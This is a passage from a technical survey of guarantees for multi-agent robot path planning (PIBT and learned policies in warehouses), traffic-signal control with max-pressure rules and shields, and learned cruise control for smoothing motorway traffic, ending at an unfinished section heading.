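The proof relies on the fact that the robot with the highest priority always gets the cell it tries first. Any robot in that cell can move on around the loop, pushing others ahead of it if necessary. Even if the loop is full, all the robots on it can move forward one cell together. The highest-priority robot therefore gets one cell nearer its goal at every step and arrives within *D* steps. Its priority then drops, and another robot has the highest priority. Since priorities rise while robots are under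 way, every robot that hasn't arrived eventually has the highest priority.

This is stronger than an ordinary liveness property, because it includes a deadline. But the deadline can be very late. With 20 robots on the 10 × 10 warehouse floor, it is 18 × 20 = 360 steps. With 10,000 robots on an empty floor of 256 × 256 cells, it is 5.1 million steps, or 59 days at one step per second.

The theorem also doesn't ensure that all robots are at their goals at the same time, because one robot may force another to move off its goal. This usually doesn't matter for deliveries, since a robot that arrives gets a new goal and leaves, but it does matter if a robot has to stand still while a worker takes items from its shelf.

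The guarantee doesn't hold on maps with dead ends. In the example, the shelf in cell 6 makes cell 3 a dead end, so cells 2 and 3 don't lie on a common loop. After the first step, A is in cell 2 and needs to enter cell 3, where C is. C can only leave through cell 2, which would mean swapping with A, so A waits in cell 2 and C stays blocked. Both priorities rise equally at every step, so A always ranks above C and neither ever moves.

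*Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) says PIBT can't resolve dead ends because of this fixed order, and proposes temporary priorities. If C ranked above A, C would push A aside and leave, and A could then enter. Removing the shelf would also solve the problem, because C could move down into cell 6. A would then reach cell 3 in two steps.

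Warehouse designers can check the loop condition on a floor plan. One-way aisles that form a ring satisfy it. Two rings joined by a single doorway fail it because the cells on either side of the doorway share no loop, even though every cell lies on a ring.

### Robots that turn or run late

Okumura's proofs assume that all robots move in step and that one robot can enter a cell just as another leaves it. Real robots often have to turn before they move. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a robot that has to rotate stays in its cell at the next step, even if it has reserved another, so the robot behind it can't move in as planned. The paper adapts PIBT to such robots. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) takes a related approach, in which robots plan short sequences of actions instead of single ones.

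Robots may also run late. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) presents a version for robots that don't move in step. Its guarantee requires a floor that stays connected if any one cell is blocked. It also requires fewer robots than cells, because robots that aren't synchronised can't all move round a full loop at the same time.

Planning one step at a time also wastes moves. When two robots need to pass each other, the lower-priority one may retreat cell by cell when it could have stepped aside earlier. Okumura, Tamura and Défago's winPIBT plans several steps ahead, which usually shortened the paths in their tests. winPIBT also reduced livelock, which PIBT can still produce on tasks that its theorem doesn't cover.

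### Freezing robots or giving them a second choice

PIBT can serve as a collision filter for robots that learn, although it involves no learning itself. These robots choose their actions separately, so their choices can conflict.

Many earlier systems used a filter that stopped robots whose proposed moves conflicted. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang et al., 2024) shows how this leads to deadlock. If two robots head for the same empty cell, the filter stops both. A third robot that was about to enter one of their cells then has to stop too, and the filter repeats its check until no conflicts remain. At the next step, the same robots may propose the same moves and freeze again.

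Their alternative, CS-PIBT, runs PIBT but ranks each robot's five actions by the probabilities its policy gives them instead of by distance to the goal. When two robots choose the same cell, the one with higher priority gets it and the other tries its next choice. The method works with any learned policy without retraining, and only robots in conflict have to coordinate.

The researchers compared the two filters on a 32 × 32 grid with obstacles in 10% of the cells. They used MAGAT, a trained neural network in which nearby robots exchange messages. A run succeeded only if every robot came to rest at its goal. The table gives the success rates. A dash means the researchers report no result.

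| Robots | Share of open cells | MAGAT, freezing | MAGAT, CS-PIBT | PIBT without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 11% | 42% | 97% | 98% |
| 200 | 22% | 0% | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | 33% | – | 0% | 55% |
| 400 | 43% | – | – | 40% |

Using CS-PIBT instead of freezing as the filter greatly improved results without changing the policy. A much smaller network, which could handle only about 10 robots with freezing, succeeded in 88% of runs with 100 robots under CS-PIBT. In crowds, CS-PIBT let robots in the middle move, whereas freezing mostly let only those at the edge leave.

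Ranking the actions strictly by probability often left pairs of robots livelocked, moving back and forth between the same few cells near an obstacle. Drawing the order at random, with more probable actions more likely to come first, made livelock less common.

With 200 or more robots, however, PIBT without learning did better than the learned policy. LaCAM, a search method without learning that uses PIBT to generate moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, solved every run. Veerapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are hard to justify on a known grid if only success matters.

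Learned policies may be more useful when distances are uncertain. PIBT and LaCAM normally use the exact distance from every cell to the goal. In one experiment, reducing each distance by a random amount of up to 10% made PIBT fail completely. MAGAT doesn't use these distances, so the errors had no effect on it. Exact distances are also hard to compute for robots with many possible headings and speeds.

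Because the filter contributes so much to the results, it can hide how good a policy is. In *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024), a simple policy with CS-PIBT outperformed existing learned methods trained on far more data. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) found that CS-PIBT often improved results but made one large policy worse in mazes with few robots. When the filter overrides a policy, the robots may take actions that don't match the policy's training data. According to the paper, comparisons between policies can mislead unless they separate the policy's contribution from the filter's.

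### What remains of the guarantee

CS-PIBT prevents collisions regardless of how the learned policy ranks moves, but it loses PIBT's liveness guarantee. The proof of that guarantee assumes that the highest-priority robot's first choice is a cell nearer its goal. With CS-PIBT, that robot still gets its first choice on a suitable floor, but the policy may rank any cell first. If it ranks "right" first in one cell and "left" first in the next, the robot moves back and forth forever. Veerapaneni and colleagues state that a learned policy with this filter has no theoretical guarantee of reaching the goals.

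Veerapaneni and colleagues restore a guarantee by placing the policy and filter inside LaCAM. The policy then affects only the order in which LaCAM tries the possible moves. With enough time and memory, LaCAM tries them all, so it finds a solution if one exists. This needs a central computer, and the search can take too long in practice. With MAGAT inside LaCAM, 87% of runs succeeded with 200 robots, and none succeeded with 300. They knew of no decentralised method with such a guarantee.

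Another option is to rank cells by distance to the goal and use the policy only to break ties. The highest-priority robot still moves nearer its goal at every step, so PIBT's proof applies on suitable floors. In successful runs, this made routes about 10% shorter than LaCAM's. But with 200 robots, only 41% of runs succeeded, about half the rate of PIBT without learning. Runs can fail even when the proof applies, because it guarantees only that each robot eventually reaches its goal, and the test required all the robots to be at their goals at the same time.

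The proof also depends only on the top robot's choices, so a learned policy could rank the cells in any order for every other robot, as long as the top robot always heads for its goal.

### Ten thousand robots

Later work applied these filters to much larger groups. In *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy called SILLM to imitate the decisions of a slower planner. Nearby robots exchange information, the policy receives guidance about routes across the whole map, and CS-PIBT resolves conflicts.

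The researchers tested SILLM on six maps with up to 10,000 simulated robots. They report an average throughput (the number of goals the fleet completes per step) 137.7% higher than that of the best earlier learned method and 16.0% higher than that of the best search method. They also ran SILLM in a mock-up warehouse with 10 real and 100 virtual robots.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (2026) trained a policy without having it imitate a planner. At every step, one central network scores the possible moves in every cell of the map. Each robot combines these shared scores with the distances to its own goal and looks four steps ahead. An allocation stage then makes robots less likely to choose the same cell. The only reward is the number of goals the whole fleet completes.

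Choe trained policies on small maps with at most 140 robots, then tested them on larger maps with 10,000. The robots filled 17% to 26% of the open cells. The table compares throughput on three of the six maps. WPPL is a planner that repeatedly improves plans several steps long, and TrafficFlow adds congestion-avoiding routes to PIBT. For SILLM, the table shows the best of three versions on each map.

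| Method | Warehouse | Berlin streets | Random, 20% obstacles | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBT | 19.07 | 14.92 | 30.19 | about 7 ms |
| TrafficFlow | 27.45 | 27.12 | 39.62 | 199–286 ms |
| WPPL | 42.79 | 19.86 | 34.28 | 1.2–1.8 s |
| SILLM | 42.25 | 30.02 | 44.15 | 13–364 ms |
| Choe's policy | 42.31 | 32.99 | 47.52 | 7–9 ms |

At 42.31 goals per step, each of the 10,000 robots completes a goal every 236 steps on average, compared with every 524 steps under PIBT in the same warehouse. Much of this gap seems to come from PIBT's robots crowding onto the same shortest routes, since TrafficFlow's routes alone raised throughput by 44%.

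The fastest methods on these maps don't share PIBT's liveness guarantee. Choe's policy also has no collision filter of its own. Its robots make their final choices separately, and the simulator cancels any moves that conflict. A real warehouse would need a filter to cancel those moves.

A reward for total throughput also fails to protect individual robots. If leaving 100 robots stuck let the other 9,900 complete more goals, the policy would earn more reward by doing so. Choe acknowledges that the method doesn't address fairness between robots.

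The robots learned something like one-way traffic without any rule about direction. Choe compared policies that looked one and four steps ahead in a smaller warehouse with 400 robots. With one step, robots often entered a narrow passage from both ends, and 12.3% of robots leaving a passage left by the end they had entered. With four steps, this fell to 7.1%, and throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17 goals per step. Directions can still change with the traffic, so this pattern does not guarantee that two robots never meet head-on.

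### When more robots deliver less

Adding robots increases throughput only until they start to get in each other's way. On a one-way loop of 100 cells where a robot may enter a cell only if it was empty at the start of the step, 50 evenly spaced robots can all move at every step. With 80 robots, there are only 20 empty cells, so at most 20 robots can move per step. Factored shields imposed the same entry rule at their borders. If robots could follow each other directly, as PIBT assumes, all 80 could move.

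On Choe's random map with 20% obstacles, increasing the fleet by 20%, from 10,000 to 12,000 robots, raised throughput by about 15%, from 47.52 to 54.47 goals per step. When Choe trained a policy without the allocation stage, throughput with 12,000 robots fell by about half, to 27.85. On a map with 10% obstacles, removing the stage reduced throughput by only 2.4%.

Choe tested up to 20,000 robots on a 256 × 256 grid, where they filled more than 30% of the cells. Throughput fell abruptly at extreme densities. Choe suggests that competition for cells then links robots across large parts of the map, and the allocation stage runs out of time to settle all their claims. Many of the remaining moves conflict, and the simulator cancels them, which in effect freezes the robots. More computing time recovered some of the lost throughput, as did letting robots choose again after their moves were cancelled.

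These results are measurements, and the proofs imply only a very weak lower bound on throughput. If each of *N* robots reaches a goal within *D* × *N* steps, the fleet completes at least 1/*D* goals per step. That is about 0.002 goals per step on an empty 256 × 256 floor, whereas PIBT completed at least 14.92 per step on Choe's maps. So PIBT's theorem rules out permanent deadlock on suitable floors, but a fleet could satisfy it and still be thousands of times slower than in these tests.

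### What Amazon claims and what its paper measures

In 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its one millionth robot and claimed that a new AI model, DeepFleet, will improve the fleet's travel efficiency by 10% (Field Technologies Online, *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet*, 2025). Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes the 10% figure as Amazon's estimate.

Amazon's technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), evaluates predictions of how robots will move but doesn't test the 10% claim. The researchers trained four models on records from Amazon's warehouses and used each to predict 60 seconds of movement on seven warehouse floors left out of training, with data from seven days.

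The most accurate model overall predicts each robot's next action from its own recent history and its surroundings. Its predicted paths were 8.68 m from the true ones on average, after adjusting for differences in timing. Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. The best model's estimate of this share had a relative error of 3.4%, which in this example would mean a prediction between about 19.3% and 20.7%. The errors of the other three models ranged from 9.6% to 187%.

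Good forecasts could help a planner route robots away from a jam before it forms. The paper lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as intended uses, but it reports results for prediction, not for throughput or safety. Even in simulation, the best model relies on separate software to prevent collisions. This software makes a robot wait when its predicted move needs space that another robot has reserved.

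### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, London, where the online supermarket Ocado uses robots on a grid to fulfil orders. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and nobody was hurt. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 staff left the building, and around 100 firefighters took until after 2 a.m. the next day to bring the fire under control. Ocado had to cancel orders, as Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*.

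Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reports that the fire brigade considered the cause of the fire unclear at that stage. We therefore can't tell from the accident whether the planning software made a mistake or a robot failed to carry out a correct command.

A proof about planning could have ruled out only the first of these, because PIBT's model assumes that every robot carries out its moves exactly. It also leaves out what happens after a crash. Ocado credited its fire protection measures with containing the damage at Erith. It had introduced many of them after a safety review in 2019, the year a fire destroyed its Andover warehouse, according to Reuters.

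A breakdown can also invalidate the liveness guarantee without causing a collision. Other robots can't push a broken one out of the way, so its cell becomes an obstacle. If it stops on a ring of aisles with no other connections, the ring becomes a single aisle closed at both ends, and PIBT can deadlock there until someone removes the robot.

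## Traffic signals: guarantees about queues

PIBT's theorem implies almost nothing about throughput, but researchers have proved results about queues at traffic lights. Each agent is a junction that decides which roads get a green light, and every green light sends cars on to the next junction.

The guarantees in this section concern congestion. Preventing crashes is simpler, since a shield only has to stop conflicting directions from getting green at the same time. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), which introduced shields, used the traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road as its first example.

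### Two junctions on a loop

Suppose two junctions, A and B, lie on a one-way loop, like a large roundabout with traffic lights at its two entrances. One single-lane road leads from A to B and another from B back to A, and each road holds 20 cars. Each junction gives green either to cars already on the loop or to cars waiting to enter it. An independent learner controls the lights at each junction and receives a reward for shortening the queue at its own entrance.

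Giving green to the entrance earns both learners the most reward, so each learns to empty its entrance onto the road between them, A onto the road to B and B onto the road to A. The cars on the loop have to wait, so both roads fill up. If the first car on each road needs to continue round the loop, neither can move, whatever the lights show, because there is no space on the other road. The cars behind them can't reach their exits, and no more cars can enter.

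Spillback occurs when a queue grows back to the previous junction and blocks it. It can also happen without a loop. If junction A sends 10 cars a minute down a straight road and junction B lets only 6 out, the road's 20 spaces fill in 5 minutes. After that, A can send only 6 cars a minute, however long its light stays green.

### Writing congestion as a formula

*Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2014) shows how to compute controllers for traffic lights from requirements written in temporal logic. The table shows requirements of this kind, where *x* is the number of cars on a road, *x*_cap is the number it can hold and *L* is a limit.

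| Requirement | Formula | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The queue never exceeds *L* | □ (*x* ≤ *L*) | a short queue that never moves |
| The queue eventually stays within *L* | ◇□ (*x* ≤ *L*) | any queue before then |
| The road keeps getting green | □◇ (green) | greens that are hours apart |
| The road never stays full | □ (*x* = *x*_cap → ◇ (*x* < *x*_cap)) | a road that is full for hours at a time |

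The first requirement is a safety property, and the others are liveness properties. Designers can add deadlines to the liveness properties by repeating the "next" operator. A useful specification usually combines several requirements, because each one alone allows some kind of bad traffic.

### A finite model of a road network

Coogan and colleagues model traffic as a flow between roads. While a road has green, the number of cars that leave it in one time step is

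min { *x*, *c*, (α/β) × free space on the next road }

Here *c* is the most cars that can cross in one step, β is the share of them that turn into the next road, and α is the share of that road's free space available to them. If the cars turn into several roads, the road with the least room for them sets the limit.

For example, suppose 15 cars are waiting and up to 20 could cross. Half of the waiting cars turn left into a road with 4 free spaces, all of which they can use. Then 4/0.5 = 8 cars leave, 4 to the left and 4 elsewhere. In this model, spillback from a full left road stops all cars from leaving, even if the other exit is empty, because the first car turning left blocks those behind it.

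An algorithm turns this model into a finite one in three steps:

1. Divide the possible traffic states into boxes, such as "0 to 10 cars on road 1 and 20 to 30 on road 2".
2. For every box and every setting of the lights, work out which boxes the network could be in one step later, given any arrivals within assumed limits.
3. Solve a game on the boxes and store the winning light settings in lookup tables.

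The second step is fast because the algorithm calculates a road's next queue at only two corners of the box, where it is longest and shortest. These corners are known because extra cars on the roads before or after the road can only lengthen its next queue, and extra cars on a neighbouring road fed by the same junction can only shorten it. A full neighbour shortens the queue by holding back cars bound for both roads. The result may include changes that can't happen in the original model, so the algorithm may fail to find a controller that exists. But any controller that works for the boxes also works for the original model.

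The test network had a main road with four junctions and six side streets, and one step lasted 15 seconds. Coogan and colleagues required that:

- each of the four stretches of the main road eventually holds at most 30 cars and stays that way;
- the side streets keep getting green;
- each green at the last junction lasts at least two steps, for instance to let pedestrians cross.

Three of the stretches hold 50 cars, so the first requirement leaves room for all the cars the previous junction can send in one step. Under a fixed timetable, those stretches repeatedly filled up. The computed controller provably meets all the requirements from any starting state, as long as arrivals stay within the assumed limits.

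The computation covered 6,528 states (408 boxes times 16 light settings) and took about 47 minutes on a laptop. On a regular grid, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of roads. With four ranges per road, 10 roads need about a million boxes and 20 roads need about a trillion. Coogan and colleagues used larger boxes for light traffic to keep the number low. For larger networks, they suggest dividing a region into districts and using assume-guarantee reasoning.

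The model also turns away cars that arrive at the edge of the network when the entry road is full, so a queue outside doesn't violate any requirement. The researchers also describe a stricter version that treats any overflow as a separate state the controller must avoid.

This controller does not learn, but for a safety property such as □ (*x* ≤ *L*), the same boxes could serve as the model for a shield around learning agents that control the lights.

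### Comparing the queue with the road ahead

Max-pressure control avoids the exponential growth because each junction uses only the counts on its own roads. The pressure of a traffic movement is

pressure = cars waiting − Σ (share turning into road *j* × cars on road *j*)

The junction multiplies each pressure by the rate at which cars can cross. It then adds up the results for each phase, which is a set of movements that get green together, and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

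Suppose 12 cars wait on a main road and the road ahead of them holds 9, so the pressure is the difference, 3. On the cross street, 7 cars wait and the road ahead holds 1, so the pressure is 6. If cars cross at the same rate in both directions, the cross street gets green, although the main road has the longer queue. If the main road had three times as many lanes, so that its cars could cross at three times the rate, its pressure would be multiplied by three, and it would get green with 9 against 6.

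A traffic network is stable if the expected number of waiting cars, averaged over time, stays below some finite limit. *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* (2022) defines demand as feasible if some sequence of light settings can, in the long run, serve every movement faster than cars arrive. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) sets out the main theorem, which is that max-pressure control keeps the network stable whenever demand is strictly inside the feasible region. No controller can keep the network stable when demand is outside that region. Max-pressure control needs no central computer or forecast of demand.

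Proofs of this kind track a single number, *V* = ½ Σ *q*², where *q* is the length of each queue. *SIGMA* (2026), which proves such a result for the approaches to one junction, shows that the expected change in *V* at each step is at most

*K* − ε × (total number of waiting cars)

The constant *K* reflects random variation in arrivals and departures, and ε is the spare capacity on each approach. When more than *K*/ε cars are waiting, *V* tends to fall, so the queues can't keep growing. The average number of waiting cars is therefore at most *K*/ε.

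Suppose two roads meet at a junction with clear exits, and the light lets one car through per step. At every step, a car arrives on each road with probability 0.4. Serving each road half the time would leave a spare capacity of 0.1 per road. Here *K* is 0.5, so on average at most 5 cars are waiting. If the arrival probability rises to 0.45, the limit is 10 cars, and at 0.49 it is 50. At 0.5 there is no spare capacity, so there is no limit. The theorem guarantees a finite average queue, but the queue can still be very long near full capacity.

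### When roads have limited room

The usual proof leaves out spillback. *C-MP* (2024), which adds coordination between junctions to max-pressure control, explicitly assumes that queues take up no space and that every road can hold any number of cars.

On real roads, max-pressure control can lock the loop described earlier. Suppose 40 cars are waiting at each entrance and each road on the loop has 19 cars on it. The pressure at A's entrance is 40 − 19 = 21, while the pressure of the cars already on the loop can't exceed 19. A and B therefore both give their entrances the green light, and both roads fill.

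Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013), in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control*, identified two problems with limited road capacity. A junction can give a green light to cars whose road ahead is full while cars that could move wait at red, and congestion can spread from road to road. Their solution scales the pressure according to each road's capacity. It guarantees that junctions don't waste green lights in this way, but it only reduces the spread of congestion.

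### Learning which pressure to use

*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) combines learning with a proof for roads of limited length. At each junction, two max-pressure rules score every phase from 0 to 1, one using car counts from detectors and the other using the travel times of connected cars, which transmit their positions. A learned policy sets the weight of each rule.

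Suppose the counting rule scores three phases 1, 0.8 and 0, and the travel-time rule scores them 0, 0.7 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, so the second phase gets the green light, although neither rule ranks it first. The policy can't choose a phase directly or override a fixed limit on how long any phase stays red.

The theorem covers a whole network and any policy for choosing the weights, as long as the policy doesn't use information from the future, so retraining doesn't invalidate the proof. A road of limited length can't hold an endless queue, so the theorem is about the cars waiting to enter the network. It guarantees that their average number stays finite if the demand is "strictly stabilizable".

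That condition is demanding because it requires a reference policy that tends to shrink a long outside queue from every traffic state. But if an entry road is full, no car can enter it at that moment, whatever the lights show, so it isn't clear which real networks meet the condition. The proof also relies on a limit to how much the choice of phase can matter, which follows from the limited number of cars inside the network. The same limit seems to apply to lights that choose phases at random, so the result appears to depend more on the assumption about demand than on the max-pressure rule.

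For the travel-time rule, Zhu and Tan also assume that an occupied road always lets some cars leave after a limited number of green lights. The locked loop violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that their lights would prevent it.

The method was tested in a simulation of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China. Each junction was a learning agent, and all shared one policy. Demand rose from 11,000 to 15,000 cars an hour and then fell to 13,000. The average delay was 15.6% lower than with the counting rule alone, 8.6% lower than with the travel-time rule alone and about 7% lower than with the best fixed weights. On a road network not used in training, the delay was only 2.4% higher than with a policy trained on that network. These figures don't follow from the theorem, which sets no numerical limit on delay.

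Proofs cover other learned controllers less directly. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) proves stability for the pressure rule that its learner builds on. But as Zhu and Tan point out, a policy that sets the lights directly doesn't automatically inherit the stability of a max-pressure rule.

### Shields that weigh the cost of interfering

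A learner can also control the lights directly while a shield occasionally corrects its actions. Unlike a collision, a slightly longer queue isn't a clear violation, so the shield needs another criterion for stepping in.

Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, designed shields that minimise the long-run average of

λ × interference + (1 − λ) × imbalance

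Interference is 1 when the shield changes the learner's command and 0 otherwise. In most of the experiments, imbalance is the difference between the number of cars waiting north–south and the number waiting east–west. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield less likely to change a command.

Suppose the learner's command would leave an imbalance of 4 cars and the opposite command would leave 2. With λ = 0.4, accepting the command costs 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and changing it costs 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, so the shield changes it. With λ = 0.8, accepting costs 0.8 and changing costs 1.2, so the shield accepts it. (The real calculation covers all future steps, not just one.)

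Avni and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game that treats the learner as an adversary. The shield achieves the lowest average penalty that any shield can guarantee against every possible controller. This guarantee holds only in a simplified model of one junction, which assumes random arrivals and stops counting at 6 cars on each approach. A queue of 30 therefore counts the same as a queue of 6. Avni and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't guarantee any level of performance in real traffic.

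They tested the shields in simulation on a neural network that controlled two junctions, and measured the total waiting time. In traffic like that used for training, most of the shields changed well under 10% of commands. A shield with λ = 0.4 reduced waiting time. Shields with low values of λ changed commands too often and increased waiting time, while those with λ of 0.5 or more never changed a command.

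The benefit was larger in traffic unlike the training data. When the researchers greatly increased north–south traffic to imitate a rush hour, shields with most values of λ below 0.7 reduced waiting time. This comparison favours the shields, because the researchers had designed them to penalise north–south queues more heavily, while the neural network had not been prepared for this traffic.

In another test, the researchers trained controllers with different shares of through traffic, from 65% to 90%, and ran each one in all these conditions. Shields consistently reduced waiting time and made the controllers' results more similar. Another controller worked well at first, but then left the main road on red until traffic stopped across the whole city. A shield kept traffic moving by changing only 20 commands.

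### Updating the shield as traffic changes

A shield's model can also become outdated, for instance when an accident diverts traffic. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) update the model while the lights are running. Their program estimates arrival patterns from recent traffic, raises the model's maximum queue length when it detects longer queues, and regularly computes a new shield.

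This requires a much faster computation. Pranger and colleagues estimate how likely the controller is to give each command, instead of treating it as an adversary. With queues of up to 9 cars, their method computed a shield in 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for the earlier method. With queues of up to 30, the new method took 15.5 seconds. However, its shield is optimal only against a controller that behaves as estimated, not against the worst possible one.

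In the first experiment, the lights at a single crossing changed every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65%. In the second, Pranger and colleagues blocked a highway in a simulation of Helsinki, which sent traffic onto smaller roads. They put shields at six junctions. In both experiments, the shields reduced waiting time by orders of magnitude. But the original controllers were easy to improve on, since one followed a fixed timetable and the other suited only normal traffic. The researchers left tests on controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning to future work.

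Each shield covers one junction, so adding junctions takes little extra work, but nobody has proved that the shields work well together. On the loop, a shield that balances the queues at A could keep giving a green light to a long entrance queue after the road to B had filled, because its model doesn't include that road.

### More cars than the junction can carry

One objection to any guarantee about queues is that demand can exceed capacity. Suppose cars can cross a junction at 1,800 an hour while their light is green, and changing the lights takes up 10% of the time. The junction can handle at most 1,620 cars an hour. If 900 arrive on the main road and 800 on the cross street, the queues grow by a total of at least 80 cars an hour, however the junction divides the green time.

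A guarantee about queues must therefore be conditional on demand. In temporal logic, it has the form

□ (*d* ∈ *D*) → □ (*x* ≤ *L*)

where *d* is the number of cars arriving on each road per step and *D* is the set of arrivals that the designer allows for. Coogan and colleagues' guarantees are conditional in this way. If arrivals go outside *D* even once, the formula no longer requires anything of the queues.

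The max-pressure theorem has a looser condition, because it concerns long-run averages. If the overload in the example lasts for two hours, 160 cars are left waiting, even if demand over the whole day is well below capacity. The theorem doesn't limit such a peak in the queue. Engineers can keep demand within *D* by holding cars at the edge of the network, but this only moves the queue there.

Demand at a junction also depends on the routes drivers choose. Coogan and colleagues assume that a fixed share of cars turns each way, but drivers who reroute to avoid a red light would change those shares.

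## Cars that learn speeds and routes: stop-and-go waves and longer journeys

Congestion can occur even when no junction is overloaded, no cars collide and every driver follows the rules. Motorway traffic can stop and start with nothing blocking the road, because small changes of speed grow from one car to the next. City journeys can get longer because every driver takes the fastest route available. Cars that learn their speeds or routes can ease both problems or make them worse.

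### How a small slowdown grows

Imagine a line of cars at 20 m/s in which one driver briefly slows by 1 m/s. Each driver behind reacts a little late and slows by 5% more than the car in front. Twenty cars back, the slowdown is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times as large. If it keeps growing at this rate, the 62nd car behind has to stop. This is a stop-and-go wave, which travels backwards through the traffic as each car brakes and speeds up again.

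Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow from car to car. Let Δ*ᵢ* be the largest amount by which car *i*, counting from the front, departs from the steady speed. String stability then requires

Δ*ᵢ*₊₁ ≤ Δ*ᵢ* for every car *i*

If every driver slowed by 5% less than the car in front, only 36% of the disturbance would remain after 20 cars.

A guarantee against collisions does not imply string stability. The motorway proof keeps cars apart but allows braking to grow stronger along the line. The same is true of the Intelligent Driver Model, which many researchers use to simulate human drivers. It sets a car's acceleration to

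*a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*g*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is the driver's desired speed, *s* is the gap to the car in front and *g* is the desired gap, which grows with speed and with the rate of approach. The constants *a* and δ describe how briskly the driver accelerates. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) notes that the pure mathematical form of this model never produces a collision. With some settings, the model still produces waves that grow.

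### How one car can absorb a wave

A car can stop a wave by leaving room in front and driving at the average speed of the traffic. If the car ahead alternates between 10 seconds at 20 m/s and 10 seconds at 10 m/s, a car that follows at a constant 15 m/s gets 50 m closer in each slow phase and falls 50 m back in each fast one. If it enters the slow phase with 50 m more than its minimum gap, it never has to brake, and the wave does not reach the drivers behind it.

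Jang and colleagues describe an earlier test on a circular track, where 21 human drivers produced stop-and-go waves without any obstacle. When a fixed formula then controlled the speed of one car, the variation in speed fell by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%. A car can also learn to smooth traffic. In the simulations of *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one learning car in a ring of 22 cars removed the waves by settling at a constant speed. It did so both with a "greedy" reward and with a reward for the whole ring.

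A ring is an easy test, because the controlled car meets the same wave on every lap and nobody can pull into the gap from another lane. On a motorway, each controlled car meets a passing wave only once. If each human driver amplifies a disturbance by 5%, 24 of them in a row multiply it by 3.2. If one car in 25 is controlled, it must remove about 69% of each disturbance just to stop the waves growing. With one controlled car in ten, removing 36% is enough.

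### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

From 14 to 18 November 2022, researchers tested this idea with 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. The researchers belonged to CIRCLES, a consortium of four US universities. They trained more than 150 drivers and had them drive two fixed routes in the morning rush hour, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

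*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) describes the control system's two layers. A central speed planner collected traffic data and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A controller in each car then used the car's own sensors to adjust the cruise control. Some of these controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, while others used explicit formulas or repeated optimisation.

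The researchers trained the learned controllers in simulation and used the highway only to test them. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they trained one for Interstate 24. A simulated car at the front replayed a drive recorded on the highway, followed by one learning car and 24 simulated human drivers. The reward penalised harsh acceleration, overly large gaps and the fuel used by those 25 cars, so the learning car learned to help the traffic behind it as well as itself.

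Before the test, Jang and colleagues compared candidate controllers in simulations where 4% of cars used them. They combined a learned controller for low speeds with another for high speeds, because the low-speed controller alone cut the average speed of free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter. The table shows how the combination changed traffic compared with human drivers alone. Its ranges cover two versions of the speed planner.

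| Simulated traffic | Fuel economy | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | +3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | +21% to +30% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | no change | +2% | no change |

These figures come from only a few recorded drives, and throughput results differ between simulations. Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller on six recorded drives not used in training, with 8 controlled cars among 200. When human drivers could change lanes, fuel economy rose by 6% to 15%. On the drive with the largest gain, throughput fell by 5% because the controlled cars left larger gaps. Allowing larger gaps generally saved more fuel but let fewer cars through. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of a Californian freeway that used multi-agent learning for 10% of the cars. Average fuel consumption fell by 25% with no loss of throughput.

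### A safety layer without a proof

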